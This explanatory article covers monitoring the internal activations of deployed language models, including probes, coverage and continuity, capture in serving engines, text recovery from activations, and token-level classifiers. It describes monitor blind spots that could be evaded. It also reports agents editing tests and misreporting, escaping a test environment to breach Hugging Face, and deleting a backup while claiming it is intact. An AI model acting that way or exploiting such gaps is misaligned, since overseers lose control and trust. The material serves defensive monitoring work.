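# Monitoring the Internals of Deployed AI Systems: Coverage and Continuity

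## Internal states, monitoring and the kinds of coverage

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called its internal states, which the computer normally discards soon afterwards. Monitoring the internals of a deployed model means reading some of these numbers while people are using the model and checking them for signs of a failure, such as helping with a weapon, giving the user a false report, or, for an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), trying to get around a restriction. The companies that run the models do most of this monitoring, because the numbers exist only on the machines where the models run.

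Researchers first trained small classifiers on internal states as basic research, to find out what information a trained network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes how later work turned these diagnostic tools into safety monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places such classifiers at the bottom layer of the company's monitoring of its own models.

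Developers also test models before release, and the case for monitoring begins with the limits of those tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. It points out that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models detect when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter. Monitoring real use solves only part of this problem, because a monitor also reads only some of what happens, often late.

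### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "Is the river bank steep?" and a model of the transformer type, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Here it would typically produce six: "Is", "the", "river", "bank", "steep" and the question mark. (A real service adds the operator's instructions and some markers, which this example leaves out.)

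For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list is the same length for every token in a given model, ranging from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this point, the vector for "bank" is the same whether or not the sentence is about loans.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to them. For layer k, leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic is:

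m = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = m + MLP(m)

Here h is the running vector for a token, and m is its value halfway through the layer. Each layer adds to h rather than replacing it, so h is always the sum of the original lookup and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.

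Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with a key for that token and for every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more its token's "value", a third vector, contributes to the update of the current token's vector. In the example, attention at "bank" can give "river" a large weight and copy information from it, so that the vector for "bank" then differs from the one in a sentence about loans. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, associate the MLP step with transforming features and retrieving facts.

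In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "river" therefore contains nothing about "steep", which comes later, and only the vector for the final question mark can draw on the whole question. Judging the full prompt from a single token's vector requires choosing a token near the end of the prompt.

From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer for one token. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers computes 360 activations for the six-token prompt, or 2.9 million numbers. An exchange of 500 tokens yields 30,000 activations, or 240 million numbers.

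After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the next-token probabilities are softmax(W · LN(h)). LN rescales the vector h, the matrix W produces one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system then picks a token, perhaps "Yes".

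The system had all six prompt tokens from the start, so it ran them through the layers together. This phase, called prefill, ends with the first token of the answer, "Yes". In the next phase, decode, "Yes" goes through all the layers and yields the next token, which goes through in turn, one pass per token, until the model produces a special end token. The system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing the prompt on every pass. According to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), arithmetic typically limits the speed of prefill, while decode spends most of its time loading the model's weights and the stored keys and values from memory.

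A monitor receives activations for the prompt in bulk, before the user has seen any of the answer, and activations for the answer one token at a time, with a chance to stop the answer at each token. How easily a monitor can read these activations depends on the serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once.

### Reading activations and reading text

A person can't interpret a list of 8,000 numbers by reading it, so researchers most commonly use a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. They collect texts with the property and texts without it, run both through the model, keep the activations from a chosen layer and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The simplest probe learns one weight for each number in the vector and computes a weighted sum, and a high total means that the property is probably present. This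 works to the extent that the model represents the property as a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues report support for that assumption for some concepts and counterexamples for others. A high score also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that they reuse activations the model computes anyway.

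The alternative is to read text. Every deployed model produces outputs, and many also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how a second language model can read the chain of thought and flag, for example, a stated plan to cheat on a coding task. Text needs no decoding, and a text monitor can work without access to the model's internals, whereas an activation monitor needs that access and is closely tied to one model. Sisodia's *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets out this trade-off.

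Suppose a coding agent edits a failing test so that it passes and then writes "All tests pass." The output is true but leaves out the edit. The chain of thought may include the plan to edit the test or omit it, or the agent may be running without written reasoning. In all of these cases, the model produces activations for every token. Internal monitoring is based on the hope that these activations carry some trace of what the text leaves out.

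How much activations add to the transcript in practice is disputed. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes both the hope that activations give better predictions than the transcript alone and the doubts about it. Anyone who has the model's weights and the exact tokens can recompute the activations, apart from small numerical differences, so the weights and tokens together already determine everything the activations contain. But activations can provide this information in a form that a very small classifier can use, possibly before the model has written anything suspicious.

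### Recall, false positive rate and base rate

All detectors make two kinds of error, and three ratios describe how often they occur. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 exchanges contain a real failure.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All exchanges | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that contain a failure, here 0.1%, and it depends on the traffic, not the detector. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, despite the high recall and low false positive rate, because harmless exchanges outnumber failures by almost a thousand to one. If the base rate dropped to one in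 100,000, the same detector would still raise about a thousand false alarms in 100,000 exchanges, which would contain only one failure.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. OpenAI tunes its probes towards recall and accepts the resulting false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

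In a laboratory test, researchers know which cases are failures, so they can fill in the whole table. In deployment, they learn the truth only about cases that someone reviews, which are mostly flagged cases, so they don't see the ten misses. One remedy is to review some unflagged traffic as well. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes on for review. With the numbers above, such a sample would contain nearly 5,000 exchanges and, on average, 0.5 missed failures.

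The unit of counting matters too. A false positive rate of 1% per exchange is different from 1% per token, because a 500-token answer gives a detector 500 chances to raise a false alarm.

### Four kinds of coverage

A statement such as "we monitor 99% of traffic" does not make clear what the 99% is a share of, or whether the monitors would detect the failure the listener has in mind.

Workload coverage is the share of a model's uses that have monitoring switched on. The same model may run in a public chat product, in the products of other companies, in its developer's internal coding tools, in safety tests and in further training. These often run on different software, and a team that has installed monitors in one place has not thereby installed them in the others. Within a monitored workload, traffic coverage is the share of exchanges that the monitors read. (An exchange here is a whole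 conversation or agent run, from the opening message to the last reply. It can be as short as one question and one answer.)

Site coverage describes which layers and token positions inside the model a monitor takes activations from. In the 60-layer model above, a probe at one layer and one token of a 500-token exchange reads one of 30,000 activations. This fraction overstates the gap. Elhage and colleagues observe that information a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless another layer removes it, and attention gathers information from earlier tokens into later ones. But even a probe that works well will miss anything that first appears in the answer if it reads only the prompt.

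Concept coverage is the range of failures that the readers can detect. It can't be reliably expressed as a percentage, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail.

A company can have full coverage of one of these four kinds and none of another. For example, a company whose only product is a chat service might run a probe for questions about biological weapons on every token of every conversation. Its workload and traffic coverage would both be 100%. But if the model started to invent refund policies and present them to customers as fact, the company would get no alarm, because its concept coverage for false statements is zero.

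Workload coverage was lacking in a July 2026 incident in which agents running on an OpenAI research model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The monitors could therefore catch nothing in these evaluations, however well they worked elsewhere.

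Multiplying the percentages together gives the share of failures within the monitors' reach only if failures are spread evenly over uses and exchanges, which is unlikely. An attacker who learns which product lacks monitors, for example, has a reason to target it. Rao and colleagues list as an open question whether developers should set the scope of monitoring by risk level or tailor it to the use case, and a single average does not show which approach a developer has chosen.

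### Continuity, from one audit to every token

At workshops that NIST held in 2025, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The word "continuous" covers a range of practices. Continuity here means how often a person or program takes a reading, and how soon after the event. It is separate from coverage, since a team could read every exchange in full but only once a month.

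This example shows what monitoring would miss at each degree of continuity. An agent spends an afternoon tidying a company's server. In its third turn (a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user), it deletes the only backup, then ends the turn by reporting that the backup is intact.

An audit before release would not have included this server. Auditors run a set of test prompts and read the internals once, so they miss failures that depend on conditions absent from the tests, such as unusual tools, very long sessions or a trick that users discover after launch. OpenAI warns that if a model recognises the tests, developers can overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use.

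Periodic samples cover real use. A team that examines one exchange in a thousand every week will find frequent failures and can follow slow changes in how people use the model. It will be late to find anything brief, such as a prompt that defeats the model's restrictions and circulates for one weekend. It will probably miss a severe event that happens only once, since the afternoon on the server has one chance in a thousand of being sampled.

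If reviewers check every exchange after it ends, they don't need luck to find the deletion, and they find it that evening. By then the backup has been gone for hours and the user has relied on a false report. The review comes too late to prevent any harm that is complete before the exchange ends. The delay may be minutes for short conversations, but it can be much longer for agent runs. Such a review is still early enough to suspend the account of someone who keeps asking for dangerous help.

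A check at the end of each turn would catch the false report at about the time the user receives it, and would stop the agent from building on it in turn four. It would come too late to prevent the deletion or any other irreversible act within a turn, such as sending an email or uploading a file. Turns also have no fixed length, so the time between checks would vary. OpenAI runs a reviewer that reads text at the end of each turn in some of its internal workloads. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer also runs whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, and that the company is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes between reviews.

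Scoring every token is the densest monitoring a language model can have. If a model starts writing a command to delete a backup, the score can rise before the command is complete, and a system that waits for the score before executing the command can block the deletion. Without that wait, the alarm comes too late to save the backup. Similarly, when a service shows text to the user as the model writes it, an alarm at token 300 comes after the user has read most of the first 299 tokens. Some failures are also not visible in any single exchange. A person who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions across several accounts may never push any token's score above the threshold. Finding that pattern requires a slower review that compares exchanges.

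## Capturing internal states while a model serves users

A researcher can save a model's activations on their own machine with a few lines of code. Developers write most open models in PyTorch, a library that lets a researcher attach a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer and can save the vectors it receives. A production model runs inside a serving engine, which spreads the work over several chips and skips any computation it can avoid. These optimizations determine which activations exist, where they are and whether a hook runs at all. Most of the public evidence about these optimizations comes from two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang.

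### How serving engines rearrange the computation

GPUs, the chips that run most language models, work most efficiently on many tokens at once, so an engine merges requests as they arrive, which is called continuous batching. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering account from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long list during prefill. If three users send prompts of 6, 40 and 200 tokens, a layer produces a single block of 246 vectors with no boundaries between prompts, and a monitor needs the engine's scheduling records to match vectors to users. A 2025 bug report for SGLang describes hidden states (the usual name for activations in engine documentation) that were correct for single requests but were attached to the wrong requests in batches. Such a bug would make a monitor flag one user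 for what another had written.

Engines also split long prompts into chunks and process them in several passes to limit memory use. With this chunked prefill, the activations for one prompt arrive in pieces. A probe that uses the whole prompt must carry an intermediate result from chunk to chunk, and a probe that reads only the last prompt token must identify the final chunk. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026), a monitoring system for vLLM, handles both problems by keeping a small running record for each request, indexed by the slot the engine's scheduler assigned to it. This lets the engine continue batching and chunking as before.

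Large models don't fit on one chip, so Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, on eight GPUs. In the usual arrangement, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of each update to the residual stream, and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before the addition captures only a fragment, while one that runs after it on all eight GPUs captures eight copies of the same vector. Goodfire therefore reads the residual stream just after the GPUs merge their results. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a capture tool that instead labels each piece with the GPU it came from and leaves the joining to later software. That suits later analysis, but a live monitor that needs the joined vector can't score a token until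 the pieces are together.

Recorded execution graphs are harder to work around. A single pass through a model consists of many small GPU operations, which the CPU normally launches one by one. According to SGLang, a CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and then replays it, avoiding the overhead of separate launches. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it doesn't run during the replay. The operator can switch the graphs off, or write the monitor as a GPU operation and record it with the rest of the model, as DMI-Lib and GateWatch do. The graphs used to matter mainly for decode. SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph* explains that a single graph of the whole pass doesn't suit prefill, because the number of tokens varies. It describes a workaround that records roughly one graph per layer and pads the input to the nearest recorded length, so a monitor has to ignore the padding.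 SGLang now uses a newer variant for prefill by default. In its own test on the model gpt-oss-120b, this made prefill up to 1.7 times as fast as running without graphs, so a monitor that requires switching them off can make prefill much slower.

Some quantities are never written to memory. Fast attention software computes, uses and discards the attention weights within one GPU operation, and Yu and colleagues list these weights as inaccessible unless someone rewrites that operation. The residual stream is easier to capture. In their test on a small model, reading it left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, while reading queries and keys at 16-bit precision changed the output slightly because it prevented the compiler from merging some steps.

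Another gap comes from the reuse of cached prompts. When a request begins with the same tokens as a recent one, OpenAI's supported models by default reuse the stored keys and values instead of processing those tokens again. The model computes no new activations for the repeated part, so a probe has nothing to read there. In a 2025 discussion of SGLang's code, *Fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, a user sent the same prompt several times and got back the hidden state of only one token. This matters most for agents, which typically resend their whole history at every turn, so most of their input can come from the cache. A monitor loses nothing if it scored those tokens the first time and kept the scores with the cache entry. But a newly installed probe can't score a cached prompt until the entry expires or someone recomputes it. The probe may still pick up some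 of what it missed from later tokens, though less directly, because they attend to the cached ones.

Engines have also started to skip parts of prefill. The research group LMSYS (2026) reports that when the SGLang engine runs DeepSeek V4.1, layers 0 to 20 process every prompt token, but layers 21 to 39 process at most the last 128 tokens of each request in a chunk. If the engine handles an 8,000-token prompt in one chunk, a probe at layer 30 can read at most 1.6% of it. The site coverage a monitor can reach therefore depends on the engine's settings as well as on the model.

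Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes the model's activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) measured the smallest distance between the final-layer activations of any two test prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.3 at full precision, 2.3 with 4-bit weights and 6.6 with 8-bit weights. These distances show that a probe receives different vectors at different precisions, though not how much its scores would change. An operator who trains a probe on a full-precision copy needs to test it again on the quantised model that serves users.

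In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, puts the speedup at up to two to five times. The large model computes activations for every guess, including the ones it rejects, so a monitor has to discard the readings for rejected tokens or it will score text that never becomes part of the answer. Several recent draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so engines already contain code for moving hidden states, which is useful for monitoring. Another post from LMSYS (2026) describes a set-up that runs prefill and decode on separate machines and sends the hidden states for the draft model from the first to the second, along with the stored keys and values. A monitor that keeps a running score for each request would have to send that score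 too.

### Harvesting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

To train a sparse autoencoder on a very large model, Goodfire needed activations from billions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. At 100 tokens a second, collecting activations from 3 billion tokens would have taken about a year, so Goodfire modified a copy of SGLang.

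The main difficulty is that the model produces activations faster than the computer can move them off the GPU. If the GPU had to wait for each transfer to the CPU, the model would run much more slowly. Goodfire's software first copies each block of activations into a staging buffer, a reserved area of GPU memory. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can then start the next layer.

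Next, the software puts a record into a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that reuses its slots. The record is far smaller than the activations. It contains the block's location, the tokens the block belongs to, and a signal that marks when the copy is complete. A separate CPU thread, which Goodfire calls a sidecar, takes records from the queue, waits for the signal and copies the block into a part of main memory that allows fast transfers.

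A writer thread then splits each merged batch back into separate texts, works out the position of every token in texts that the engine processed in chunks, labels the results, compresses them and saves them to disk.

With this pipeline, Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines processed 3 billion tokens in six hours, a job that would have taken one machine about 60 hours. This produced about 33 TB of compressed data from a single layer. Goodfire estimated that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same hardware.

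Goodfire avoided decode because it needed only training data, so it could prepare complete texts beforehand, including the model's own answers, and feed them in as prompts. It also did without CUDA graphs, which it judged to matter mainly for decode. A live monitor can't skip decode or do without CUDA graphs in the same way, because a false report or a dangerous command appears during decode. Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest that capture also slows decode more than prefill. On a small model, DMI-Lib added 1.4% to prefill time and 5% to decode time. When they removed its GPU staging buffer and used Python hooks instead, the added time rose to 22% for prefill and 64% for decode.

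An operator could still use Goodfire's method afterwards by running finished transcripts through the model again as prompts. This recovers the activations for the answer at the faster speed of prefill, but it requires a second pass and happens too late to intervene.

### What vLLM and SGLang offer

Both engines can now return hidden states, though neither option was built for monitoring live traffic. SGLang has a setting that returns them with the answer. The code in the 2025 discussion copies them to the CPU and converts them into ordinary lists of numbers, which is slow for large amounts of data.

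vLLM has had a built-in method since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms explains that it takes advantage of the code for speculative decoding. The engine loads a dummy draft model, which receives hidden states from the layers the operator has chosen and, instead of guessing tokens, stores them in its own section of the key-value cache. A connector then writes them to disk. Because the hidden states share the cache's memory system, the method works with chunked prefill and with cached prompts. But it saves only the prompt tokens, and the first version of the connector holds up other work while it writes. A prompt of about 8,000 tokens yields 268 MB from four layers of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends the feature for training draft models, for training smaller models to copy larger ones and for offline analysis. It doesn't list monitoring.

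*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents an IBM plug-in that lists monitoring among its uses. The plug-in can read chosen internal states without affecting the answer, or change them to steer the model. Yu and colleagues compared an earlier version with DMI-Lib and with the debugging output of NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM. In these live-serving tests, each tool had to copy every layer's hidden states to main memory. In a separate test on batches of stored prompts, Yu and colleagues compared DMI-Lib with ordinary PyTorch hooks at seven points in each layer.

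| Tool | Test | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook | Live serving, 1 request a second | 5 to 8 times the usual time per token |
| TensorRT-LLM debugging output | Live serving, low request rates | About twice the usual time per token |
| DMI-Lib | Live serving, up to 16 requests a second | Less than 10% more time per token |
| PyTorch hooks | Stored prompts, 7 points per layer | 34–60% overhead |
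| DMI-Lib | Stored prompts, 7 points per layer | 0.4–6.8% overhead |

Yu and colleagues were comparing their own tool, DMI-Lib, with its rivals, and they used a version of vLLM that came before the built-in method. *vLLM Hook*'s own documentation is much more favourable to the plug-in. It reports low delays that don't grow with the length of the prompt, but for a mode that reads only the last token. Both results could be right if most of the delay comes from moving data, since the first test moved every vector from every layer and the second moved very few.

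The connection between GPU and CPU limits even an efficient tool. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 capture points in a prefill-only test, including the attention weights, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. DMI-Lib lets the operator either keep every reading and let the model slow down, or keep the model running and stop reading some requests, which in one test cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. One of its built-in rules skips the requests that arrived most recently. Under that rule, some traffic goes unmonitored at busy times, and someone who knew this could try to avoid detection by sending a harmful request during a surge. A monitor with such a rule should at least log which requests it skipped.

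### Reading in place or recording

Goodfire's 33 TB for 3 billion tokens works out to 11 KB per token for one layer. At that rate, a service that processes a trillion tokens a day would need 11 PB (11,000 TB) of storage a day to record one layer for every token. It would take a little over four minutes to process as many tokens as Goodfire's whole dataset contains. Storing a four-byte probe score for every token would take 4 TB a day.

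Each additional layer adds 11 PB a day, because the vectors have the same length throughout the model, so 60 layers would fill 660 PB a day. Smaller models still need a lot of storage. Gemma-2-9B, the model that Spanioli and David used, has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes 7 KB per layer and 301 KB for all layers, or about 300 PB a day without compression.

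The alternative is to read the activations on the GPU and keep only the result. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 small classifiers inside vLLM, drawing on all 42 layers, and the engine kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Each classifier checks whether a handful of sparse-autoencoder features are active and combines the results with a simple logical rule. The system stores only whether a feature has appeared so far, or how often, which takes about 1 KB per request for all 1,000 classifiers. The test used a single GPU and a fairly small model, and many of the classifiers were artificial, included only to measure the load. It still shows that a monitor can draw on every layer without moving the activations off the GPU.

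The drawback of reading in place is that if researchers develop a better probe next month, they can't apply it to this month's scores. Storing either the activations or the text would solve this problem, but text takes far less space. A token stored as a vocabulary number takes up no more than four bytes, so a trillion tokens again take up at most 4 TB, and the operator can recompute the activations from them once the new probe is ready. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, storing the activations takes about 2,750 times as much space as storing the tokens.

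Reading internal states in place is the only practical way to monitor all traffic continuously. Recording them makes sense for a small share of exchanges, such as flagged cases and a random sample, because it avoids recomputing them later. Recording one exchange in a thousand would produce about 11 TB of data a day for one layer.

### Recovering text from stored activations

Research since 2025 has largely ruled out the idea that activations are better for privacy than text because people can't read them. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in standard transformer models, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same vector at the last token. The exceptions require weights that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing. They also compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two with the same vector.

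Their method for recovering text, SIPIT, relies on the fact that a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose an attacker has the model's weights and the activations from one layer for the prompt "Is the river bank steep?" The attacker runs candidate first tokens through the model until one, "Is", produces the first stored vector. Keeping "Is" in place, the attacker tries candidates for the second position until "the" matches, and continues this way to the end of the prompt. To avoid trying the entire vocabulary at each position, SIPIT uses gradients, which show how to change a guess to bring its vector closer to the target.

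On GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, the method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. Quantisation did not prevent recovery. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. It needs the activation at every position. The proof implies that the activation at the last position alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it to future work. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of the failures were common function words, while names and other content words were recovered almost perfectly.

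Real prompts are much longer, and an attacker may not have the weights. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. For an attacker without the weights, they trained a second model to translate activations back into text, and it scored 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. To train this translator, the attacker must collect activations for their own texts. The attackers they consider include an outside safety auditor who has permission to read activations and secretly keeps them. They also tried four defences: quantisation, randomly dropping values, adding noise to the input, and a formal privacy method based on adding noise. None stopped the attack that works without the weights unless it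 made the model much less useful.

Scores reveal far less, but an attacker with the weights and the probe could in principle apply the same trial and error to a precise score for every token. If the operator rounds the scores, or keeps only the highest one in each exchange, the attacker has much less to match.

These results matter for promises about data retention. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, in which the provider agrees not to keep their content. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain prompts or model responses after processing a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* uses nearly the same wording for the older version of its agreement. Neither promise mentions activations. A provider could arguably comply with this wording if it deleted the prompts but stored an activation for every token, even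 though it could use its own weights to recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to both.

Providers already keep some by-products of their customers' text. OpenAI's documentation classes the outputs of its classifiers as metadata derived from customer content, and Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Probe scores would fit the same category. Cached prompts are a more awkward case because the stored keys and values come directly from the activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues say an attacker could obtain hidden states from a leaked cache. OpenAI states that it may keep these keys and values in encrypted form on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, raises the question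 of whether automatic caching counts as retention under zero-retention agreements.

Zero retention also conflicts with the slower reviews that compare exchanges over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day retention with its model Claude Fable 5 because detection requires comparing data across time and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult to accept, and Anthropic is now introducing an option that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. OpenAI is developing a similar system, in which software examines related exchanges and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Under either arrangement, a provider that wanted to examine the model's internals more closely after an alert would need access to the customer's stored text to run it through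 the model again.

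## Probes that score every token of every exchange

Anthropic's first system for screening every exchange ran separate language models alongside Claude, the company's assistant. One model checked the prompt and another checked the answer as Claude wrote it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, which gave the system its name, Constitutional Classifiers. It targeted jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get around a model's safety training, mainly those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

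An operator must run that computation on every token, and nearly all tokens belong to harmless conversations. A probe avoids most of it by reusing activations the model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and compared their performance with that of separate classifiers of several sizes.

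One probe averaged over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. Averaging works badly on long prompts. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt score 4 and the rest score −4, the average is −3.92, close to the −4 of a harmless prompt. Another probe scored each token, smoothed the scores and kept the highest smoothed value. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and added almost no compute. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier took more compute than a probe but matched the performance of a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

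These detectors were run only on prompts and covered only biological weapons, and no attacker had specifically tried to evade them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the method to answers and to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid people to attack the complete system. Their probe scores every token as it comes, so an answer can be stopped partway through.

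### From activations to a running score

For token t, the probe computes a score z and can convert it into a probability p that the exchange is harmful:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, taken from one layer or concatenated from several. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of 4 to 98% and a score of −4 to 2%.

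Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the probe's score partway through an answer can reflect the question and everything the model has written so far. The question matters because some harmful answers look harmless without it. Anthropic had already replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which also judges the answer in the context of the prompt.

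A single score is too noisy to act on, since one odd token could stop a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They tried other window sizes and found that much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through.

In use, a 16-token window would require the serving software to keep the last 16 scores for every open conversation. The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average instead:

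aₜ = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · aₜ₋₁

The new average depends only on the new score and the previous average, so the software stores one number per conversation. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds to new scores.

The following example uses a window of four tokens, α = 0.25 and an alarm threshold of 1. I chose these values and the scores to keep the arithmetic short. The third token is odd but harmless, and harmful content begins at the sixth.

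| Token | Score | Mean of last four | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | – | −4.00 |
| 2 | −4 | – | −4.00 |
| 3 | 6 | – | −1.50 |
| 4 | −4 | −1.5 | −2.13 |
| 5 | −4 | −1.5 | −2.59 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.22 |

At token 3, the moving average is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × (−4) = −1.5. Without smoothing, the probe would have raised a false alarm there. Both averages are below the threshold at token 3 and cross it at token 8, the third harmful token.

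Smoothing therefore delays the alarm. With a 16-token window, the same jump from −4 to 4 would push the average above 1 only at the eleventh harmful token. The delay hardly matters for a long set of instructions, but a dangerous detail of only a few tokens could end before the average rises above 1.

### One label for a whole exchange

The training data has one label per exchange, harmful or harmless, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 200 harmless tokens, and only one later becomes harmful. The activations for those 200 tokens are identical, yet one copy is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If such pairs are common, ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is.

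Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving some tokens more weight than others in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

Loss = Σₜ vₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

vₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. The weights v add up to one and are largest where the smoothed score is highest. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

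In an exchange with three positions whose smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3, the first two positions each receive 0.09% of the weight and the third receives 99.8%. The loss therefore depends mostly on the third position.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

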